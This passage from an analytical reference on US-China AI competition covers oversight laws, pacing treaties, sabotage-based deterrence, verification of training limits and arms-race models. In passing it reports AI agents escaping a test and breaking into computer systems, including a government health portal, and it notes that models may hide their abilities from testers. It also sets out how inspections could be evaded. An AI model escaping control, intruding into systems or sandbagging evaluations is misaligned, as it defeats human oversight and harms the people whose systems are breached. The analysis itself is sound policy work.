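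The evidence is thin. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and cites a study of regulatory sandboxes, in which financial startups try out products under a regulator's supervision. The startups' funding rose by 15%. But a sandbox usually offers companies help and some flexibility, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of safety duties backed by fines.

The case for oversight also depends on whom the rules bind. Alexander contrasts laws like SB 53, which apply to a handful of developers, with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI systems every year for discrimination. He thinks China hopes to win by using slightly weaker models in factories and drones. A law that makes hospitals afraid to use AI helps that strategy, while one that makes OpenAI test its models doesn't and may reassure hospitals.

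### Modest rules now may avert harsh ones later

Krishnan fears that modest rules will grow into heavy regulation. Alexander fears that without modest rules a catastrophe is more likely, and that governments would overreact to it by regulating heavily.

Let *p* be the chance of a crackdown without modest rules and *q* the chance with them, and suppose a crackdown would delay American developers by *H* months. The modest rules would prevent an average of (*p* − *q*) × *H* months of delay. If they halve the chance from 20% to 10% and a crackdown would cause a year's delay, they prevent 1.2 months of it. On this ground alone, the rules would be worth having if they delayed developers by two weeks, but not if they delayed them by three months. Alexander also supposes that rules could halve the risk, but nobody has measured how much they would reduce it.

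Alexander's other premise held up poorly in 2026. He had suggested that even a very small incident might set off a panic, such as an AI inserting malicious code and bringing down a few websites. The July break-ins were about that serious, but two months later Trump signed a voluntary accord. OpenAI paused some of its own training, but Congress passed no harsh law. It may take deaths to produce the reaction he expects.

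Officials can also be strict without a law. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how the administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model only after rounds of negotiation in which the company had to demonstrate the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. For Anthropic, this was close to a licensing system without published criteria. A modest law could replace such bargaining with duties a company can plan for. This may be one reason OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a federal framework that builds on the state laws, though OpenAI would also gain from following one set of rules instead of many.

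### American caution may encourage Chinese caution

China has its own debate about whether it can pursue AI safety and still compete with the United States. People there who favor caution have to answer colleagues who say the United States isn't holding back. Visible American rules would weaken that argument. Alexander thinks they might help Chinese advocates of safety, leaving both countries better off.

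Brundage and Werner expect reassurance to have a similar effect. If Beijing believes that the United States won't use AI to undermine its authority, Chinese leaders have more "breathing room" to take precautions. If they see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, they may cut corners on safety or even go to war. But this argument is mainly about how the United States intends to use AI, and Beijing would learn little about that from a law on safety reports. It could read such a law as proof of good faith or as a sign that the United States is about to slow down. Even if it expected a slowdown, the other four reasons for oversight would still hold.

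### Disasters that start abroad

The main objection to this case is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers, who might cause an AI disaster that reaches the United States. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have a 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and that the two risks are independent. The total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. American rules that halve the domestic risk reduce the total only to 14.5%. If those rules also slow American developers, and Chinese developers respond by hurrying until their own risk is 15%, the total rises to 19.25%, so the United States would bear the burden of regulation and be slightly less safe than without it.

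Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, favor American safety efforts even without an agreement, but they take this problem seriously. They call it the "unilateralist's curse": when several actors could each cause a disaster, the least cautious one determines the outcome. China is also not the only other country involved. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 programs in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a competent person. Some belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

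They reply that countries can share safety knowledge even though their laws don't apply abroad. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever learns how to keep one under control has a reason to tell everyone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the example above, if American safety research lowered the Chinese risk to 8% and American rules still halved the domestic risk, the total risk would fall to 12.6%.

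This is a good argument for research, and for rules that lead companies to do more of it and publish what they find. It supports a licensing delay only if the developer spends the time learning something others can use. Foreign developers would also have to want the results. A safety method might make a model slower to train or less capable, so a developer in a hurry might skip it, whereas a lock against unauthorized use doesn't make a warhead less destructive. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably are easier to spread, but they also make it more useful, so sharing them could help China catch up.

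## The cases for slowing together and for deterrence

American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and two groups of writers have proposed ways around that problem. One group wants both countries to slow down under an agreement that each can verify. The other expects each country to hold back for fear that its rival will sabotage its AI projects. Neither proposal depends on China following an American example, so premise 2, that China would not do so, does little to weaken them. Both are much weaker, though, if neither country can find out what the other is building.

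### Agreed pacing

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Amodei took up the theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that Trump dismissed. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

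A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors, because doing so gives up some secrecy but little speed. Coordinating a slowdown is legally awkward because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a pact to delay better models could count as such an agreement. Congress could exempt the pact, or the government could order the slowdown itself, which would make it a form of oversight.

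A slowdown coordinated only among American companies would also shrink the American lead over China. A three-month stop would cut an eight-month lead to five months, but the lead would stay at eight if companies in both countries stopped. The United States could limit this risk by agreeing to slow down only for as long as inspectors found that China was doing the same.

Some treaty proposals go much further than Amodei. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor smaller ones, track AI chips, and outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the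 treaty harder to check. The limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the three American state laws, so nobody could train a new model at today's frontier. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

Critics object that pacing protects whoever is ahead. Babic, for example, accused Amodei of guarding a shrinking commercial lead. Chinese officials could raise the same objection about the United States, because a country that agrees to slow down while it is behind may be agreeing to stay behind. Amodei's support for chip controls makes this suspicion more reasonable, since China would be slowing down while the United States kept the best chips from it.

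An agreement could preserve the American lead or let China catch up, depending on what it limits. Suppose American models score 100 on some measure of capability and Chinese models score 80. If both countries may improve by at most 10% a year, their scores could reach 121 and about 97 after two years. If both do, the Americans keep the same proportional lead, so Beijing has reason to reject a limit on the rate of improvement. If both countries must instead stay at or below 100, the Americans stand still while the Chinese catch up. An American government would accept such a cap only if it feared loss of control more than it feared parity with China, which is again a dispute about premise 6.

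The same distinction applies to companies. A ceiling on capability lets a startup catch up with OpenAI, while a release schedule negotiated among the five largest companies would preserve their ranking. The objection that slowing down entrenches the leading companies is therefore strong against private coordination and weaker against a public limit, though a newcomer would still have to pay for its evaluators.

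### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different way to restrain both countries. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. If the United States sprinted toward superintelligence and succeeded, they argue, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If the Americans lost control of what they had built, the disaster could reach China too. Chinese leaders would find both outcomes intolerable and would rather disable the project than wait for it to finish. Knowing this, American leaders would not begin, and fear of American sabotage would restrain China in the same way.

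The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A country that wanted to stop a rival's project would start with spying and could then covertly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such sabotage is easy enough that the threat already exists, whether or not any government announces it. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear which acts would bring which response, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections.

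They use premise 5 against the people who usually rely on it. The more firmly Washington believes that whoever wins the AI race wins permanently, the more reason Beijing has to stop an American project before it finishes. Light oversight might still make American companies faster, but the United States could not safely use that speed to race to superintelligence.

The threat works only if the rival would carry it out. Let *p* be the probability, as Chinese leaders see it, that an American project is about to succeed, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the loss to China if it succeeded, and *C* the expected harm to China from American retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *s* is one half, *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, Chinese leaders would leave American developers undisturbed unless they put *p* above 20%.

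Nobody has a good way to estimate *p*. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Radar operators can recognize a missile launch, but no agreed sign separates a project close to superintelligence from an ordinary large training run. Satellite images can show that a data center has doubled in size, but not that an engineer has found an algorithm that needs half the chips. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Even insiders miss a lot, as OpenAI did with warnings about its own agents before the July break-ins. A foreign intelligence service would be looking from outside, though for something bigger, such as thousands of chips and a company's best researchers moving to one secret project.

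Timing makes this worse, because an attack looks reckless while *p* is low, and *p* could rise from negligible to near certain within months if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. An attacker would have to act during that rise. It might also have to attack repeatedly, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one after a crash. Destroying the chips would delay development longer, but that requires the most dangerous kinds of attack.

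The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. It also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The most serious objection to deterrence by sabotage, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center's power supply could black out a hospital, and the government under attack couldn't know whether it faced one limited strike or the start of a war. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND Corporation, 2025) questions the comparison with mutual assured destruction, which gives neither side a reason to strike first. Under MAIM, the country that is behind must strike before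 its rival finishes building its AI, so waiting is dangerous and a false alarm can start a conflict.

Accidents could cause false alarms. If the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into Chinese servers, Chinese officials might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack.

The theory holds up better as a description of a danger than as a plan for avoiding one. Governments may well consider sabotage if they believe a rival is about to dominate them, and it is useful to say so before anyone starts a sprint. Wang also seems worried about where the technology is heading. In an essay of 22 November he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that fears being sabotaged has a reason to show its rival that it isn't sprinting,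 which requires some form of verification.

### What inspectors could check

Sacks rejected a slowdown partly because "we can't verify". How reliable verification must be depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, each country gets 3 if both are cautious, 5 if it races against a cautious rival, and 1 if both race. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, which is less than the 3 from mutual caution when *d* is above one half. If cheating could win permanent dominance, worth 10 instead of 5, it would be worth 10 − 9*d*, and *d* would have to be above about 78%. Someone who thinks small leads become permanent therefore needs much more reliable inspections to accept a slowdown than someone who doesn't.

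| What to check | What it would show | How to evade it | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much compute a country could have | Smuggling, secret factories, renting chips abroad | Partly |
| Data centers and power use | Where large computing sites are and how big they are | Many small sites, or AI chips inside ordinary data centers | Yes, for the largest sites |
| Training runs | Whether a site trained a model above an agreed limit | Splitting a run up, or using better algorithms | No |
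| Outside evaluators | What a model can do and how its developer uses it | Hiding a model from them | In some companies, but not between rivals |

Chips are the natural place to begin because few factories can make the best ones. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips, so its records would give a good count of new ones. Counting chips made in China would require inspectors in Chinese factories. Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that present records are poor.

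A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a message and times the answer, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other chip can reply for it. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the computer. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer.

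Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that locates its chips. Beijing may not welcome it, since Chinese regulators had summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chips it sold to China. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved against such remote access on 16 November 2026.

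Large data centers are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, and cooling and networking roughly double that. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and heat sensors can suggest whether a site is running. These observations reveal a site's size but almost nothing about its purpose, since the same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

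Inspectors need access to chips to learn what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit worked out one scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which recorded run had produced them. They could confirm that the record was genuine by repeating short stretches of the training.

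Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. If a secret run had used 5% of a country's chips and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one chip from the run. But a random sample requires a complete list of chips, so smuggled chips would defeat both this check and the chip count.

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

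Evaluators inside a company can learn things that chip counts and satellite images don't show, including a model's abilities and the work that staff give it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under a timetable agreed on 3 December, the companies that signed Trump's voluntary accord are to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026. They also agreed to announce controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditors will work for American companies, so Beijing has little reason to rely on their findings. A Chinese evaluator at OpenAI, or an American one at DeepSeek, would be well placed to steal secrets. The two countries could instead agree on common tests, run them on their own models and exchange the results, but each would have to trust the other to be honest about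 which models it had tested. A model may also hide its abilities from its testers.

Because every method has gaps, most plans combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), written for RAND, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. If chip records had a 50% chance of catching a secret project, power monitoring 40% and whistleblowers 30%, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7), or 79%, barely enough for the harder case above. But they may not be independent, because a government could weaken all three at once by hiding smuggled chips in a military bunker staffed by people who couldn't leave.

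Sacks is right that the United States could not verify a comprehensive slowdown today. Baker and colleagues say that many of the verification tools still have to be built or tested against determined cheats. A ban on research into better algorithms would be especially hard to police, since a small team can do much of that work with modest equipment. But his claim is too sweeping for a limit on the very largest training runs, which need chips and electricity that outsiders can already see in part. Governments could pay for the missing tools. Until they do, he has a good argument against relying on a Chinese promise, but that is a poor reason not to try to make such promises verifiable.

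### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other, and to keep humans in charge of certain decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on volny.centrum.cz. Neither president gave up much, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

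When Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, the two sides proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted the talks as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement.

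Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington later that week. They agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for AI incidents, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

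Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These are sensible first topics because both governments would lose if terrorists gained such capabilities, and neither has to slow its own companies to discuss that risk.

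The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested possible triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an autonomous agent's unauthorized entry into computer systems in either country. Australia has already reported a similar incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to be used only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

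His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A channel that let one government quickly tell another that an incident was an accident could prevent the false alarms that make sabotage-based deterrence dangerous. The other government would have to believe the explanation, which is partly why Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that governments should talk regularly before an emergency.

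Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, and an American official can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company has kept to itself. The administration opposed Utah's reporting requirement, but the channel it has agreed to would work better if companies had to report incidents.

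Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help prepare for verification, though neither country would see the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear, because AsiaOne quotes him as referring to "any military decisions" at one point and only to "major" operations at another. He also didn't explain whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

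VOA found that no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector who examined a drone couldn't tell whether its software would wait for a human order in wartime. The understanding is a shared statement of principle and doesn't show that the two countries can police an AI agreement.

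Trump's position has shifted with the setting. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work on reasonable ones together. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he means informal understandings without an international regulator, but they rule out most of the treaties that supporters of pacing want.

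It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. The two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither appears to have announced a result by early December. Any discussions at the Shenzhen summit would not show that the dialogue took place, because it was to be a separate meeting.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. Abiri, whose case for regulation appears above, goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That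 would bring domestic oversight into the talks for the first time, and the two governments could make progress on it without agreeing to slow down.

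## How rivals respond to each other's restraint

According to premise 2, China would not follow if the United States adopted safety rules or slowed down. Beijing could respond to American restraint by holding back too, by using the time to catch up, or by carrying on as before if it had been following its own plans all along. Research on arms races is mostly about whether a rival reciprocates restraint or exploits it. It is relevant to oversight when a rule slows developers down or changes what Beijing believes about American intentions.

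### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. It describes how the armaments of two countries, *x* and *y*, change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's armaments grow. The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has (*ky*) and slower the more arms of its own it already has to pay for (*ax*). The constant *g* stands for grievance or ambition, which would lead it to arm even if its rival had no arms. The second equation describes the rival in the same way.

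Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the race settles down only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the burden of armaments outweighs the fear of the rival's arms. If *kl* is greater, the race can escalate without limit.

Suppose *a* and *b* are 0.5, *k* and *l* are 0.3, and *g* and *h* are 10. Because *ab* (0.25) is greater than *kl* (0.09), the race settles, with both countries' armaments at 50. If the first country's *g* then falls to 0, its armaments settle at 18.75 and its rival's at 31.25. The rival's grievance hasn't changed, but it cuts its armaments by more than a third because it has less to fear. Supporters of restraint can cite this result because the rival cuts too, and opponents can cite it because the rival ends up ahead.

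A one-time gesture achieves much less. If the first country scrapped everything but kept its *g* of 10, it would start rebuilding at once, and both countries would eventually return to 50. A six-month pause in AI development would likewise have little lasting effect if nobody's motives changed in the meantime.

Oversight fits most naturally into the model as a higher *a*, because it makes development more costly. Let *x* and *y* stand for American and Chinese AI development, and suppose new rules raise the American *a* from 0.5 to 0.6. The United States settles at about 38 and China at about 43. China also slows down, though by less than the United States, without passing any rules of its own.

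Restraint can do more when fear drives the race. Let *k* and *l* be 0.6, so that *kl* exceeds *ab*, and let *g* and *h* be −10, meaning that both countries are content. The balance point is 100 each, or 200 in total. If both start at 105, they still arm without limit. If one of them cuts to 90, the total drops to 195, and after some adjustment both levels fall. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, and a race driven by defensiveness is the kind that one country's cut can end.

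### What the model leaves out

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". No government in the model sets a goal, looks ahead or tries to deceive anyone. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that the model doesn't specify what *x* and *y* measure, which makes it easy to apply but hard to test.

Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. They fitted the growth very well, but he had only four data points. Smith adds that budgets could have grown in the same way if arms makers and generals in each country had pushed for more spending regardless of the other side. Later researchers have found little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from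 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

The model also assumes that governments react immediately. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows that if they react late, an arms race that would otherwise have settled can cycle repeatedly between build-up and relaxation. Beijing might not learn of an American slowdown for months, so its early behavior would be weak evidence of its eventual response.

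When applied to AI, the most serious gap in Richardson's model may be that it omits increasing returns, where each advance makes the next one easier. According to Smith, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that a race over such a technology can settle at any of several levels. An agreement might then move both countries from a high level to a low one. But increasing returns also strengthen whoever is ahead. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a successful agreement will bring greater benefits than in Richardson's model, and being cheated will do more harm.

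### Fearful rivals and aggressive ones

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1976 why the same concession can calm one rival and encourage another. In his spiral model, both countries mainly want to be safe. Each threatens the other in the hope of better behavior, frightens it instead, and takes the hostile reaction as proof that it should have been tougher. A concession can break this cycle. In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it admits. It sees a concession as weakness, demands more, and may ignore a serious warning later. The political science site Good Authority gives the usual example, the 1938 Munich agreement, which convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies.

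Jervis did not think that one model fitted every case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* lists conditions that make a concession dangerous:

- The rival is an aggressor and knows it.
- Its demands are illegitimate, and it knows that too.
- It is strong, and so likely to think that its threats worked.
- The concession gives it resources that help it take more.

Two of these conditions count against an American slowdown. China is strong, and if a lead in AI compounds, time to catch up would help China take more. The other conditions depend on China's intentions, which Americans disagree about.

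The deterrence model doesn't fit a domestic safety law well, however. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland and got it by threatening war. China hasn't threatened the United States to make California companies publish safety plans, so SB 53 gives it little reason to conclude that threats work. China could still benefit if the law slowed American developers, but premises 3 and 4 cover that danger, which doesn't depend on the United States looking weak.

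Fear can also be justified. Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout separates spirals caused by misperception from those in which states compete over security without misunderstanding each other. Explaining one's intentions helps only if the other side has misread them. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) similarly distinguishes mistrust of a rival's aims or abilities, misperception of its actions, and misunderstanding of what the rival believes about one's own side. Inspectors can correct a false belief that American companies are still training larger models, but they can't show what Washington would do with such models later.

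### Small steps and costly signals

A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can begin with a small concession. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), calling it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. The government announces the concession, explains its purpose and invites the rival to respond in kind. It carries out the concession on schedule even if the rival hasn't promised anything. If the rival responds in kind, the government takes a larger step. If the rival exploits the concession, the government retaliates in proportion and can try again later. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself.

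Osgood's small steps limit the loss from misjudging an aggressor, but they are weak evidence of good intentions because an aggressor could take them too. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a more convincing step must involve a sacrifice that a country would accept if it wanted cooperation but not if it planned to exploit it.

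The payoff tables from the start of this reference show why that is difficult. A country with the trust dilemma's payoffs gets 1 if both race and 3 if both are cautious, so it gains 2 from being believed. A country with the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs gains 4, because it can win its rival's trust and then race, getting 5 instead of 1. Both countries will make a gesture that lowers their own payoff by 1, but only the deceiver will make one that lowers it by 3. A gesture distinguishes them only if it lowers the deceiver's payoff by more than 4 and the honest country's by less than 2. The honest country therefore has to give up something that mainly a deceiver wants, such as the ability to race ahead in secret.

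Governments also tend to overestimate how clear their intentions are. Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that leaders who don't plan to expand usually assume everyone knows it, so they rarely consider how their actions look to a rival. He also thought that a country with a reputation for weak resolve could not change it with statements or symbolic acts, only by running an obvious risk or entering a damaging conflict. He was writing about threats and admitted that he lacked firm evidence, but rivals probably disbelieve promises of restraint in the same way.

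### Whether a safety law could reassure China

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Leaders can make a promise credible by making it politically damaging to break. A federal statute does this better than an executive order like Biden's, which Trump could rescind alone, because repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress.

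A safety law, however, is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. A government that wanted to dominate China with AI would also want its companies to guard their model weights and keep their agents from breaking into American systems. Such rules are no harder for an ambitious country to accept than for a peaceful one, so they fail Kydd's test. State laws are even weaker evidence, because Beijing can see that the White House is trying to overturn them. They also don't bind the Pentagon, whose AI probably worries Chinese leaders more than commercial chatbots do.

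A law could be better evidence that Washington can make American companies keep a promise. Any agreement to slow down would depend on OpenAI and its competitors obeying it. If Washington had never required them to report an incident, it would have trouble persuading anyone that it could stop a training run. The social media account linked to Chinese state media may have meant this when it asked, before the September summit, for proof that safety rules bind American companies.

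To show peaceful intentions as well, the United States would have to give up something that a country seeking dominance would need. It could delay its largest training run and let inspectors confirm the delay. That would restrain AI development and bring back the risks in premises 4 and 5.

Hostile statements may be easier to believe than friendly ones. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "a race to achieve global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that American officials could drop the talk of dominance and so strengthen Chinese supporters of caution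 without slowing American AI development.

### An experiment with a simulated AI race

Evidence about how people behave in an AI race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and earned more money. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

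Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. Players who won or tied risked losing everything if they had made unsafe choices. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen unsafe development. For those who always had, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance their predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even in the 90% version.

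The rules of the game may explain part of this, because they reward being slightly less careful than a careful rival, much as the prisoner's dilemma does. If both players always choose safe development in a nine-round game, each earns 1 point a round plus half the prize, or 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. Even in the riskiest version, where that player has a 10% chance of losing those points, the expected payoff is about 99. If both always choose unsafe development in that version, each can expect about 7.

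In analyses the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. The odds nearly doubled for a player who was level with the rival and had chosen safely in the previous round. When both players had just chosen safely, the one behind was more likely to take a risk than the one ahead.

Neither effect is firmly established. In the statistical model the researchers registered beforehand, both narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p-values of 0.057 and 0.064, against 0.05). The effect of being behind also disappeared, and may have reversed, for players who had just chosen unsafe development. The study's title therefore overstates its results. Han also received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development.

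If the effects are real, they give some support to American restraint. A careful choice by one player made a careful reply more likely. An American slowdown would also leave China less far behind, and so less tempted to take risks, but the United States might become more tempted to take them as its lead shrank.

The experiment also differs from the real race because a reckless player could lose only their own winnings. If a company loses control of a powerful AI system, its rivals may suffer too. This shared risk gives each country a reason to want the other to be careful, but a careful country also bears part of a careless one's risk. The experiment can't show how people weigh those two facts.

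### War games

War games include more military and political detail than such experiments but are usually much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years and decide how much to spend on capability and safety. The paper reports that racing tended to be destabilizing, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

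These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and there was no comparison group. The designers also decided how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much safety spending would help, so a bad ending after a race partly reflects their assumptions.

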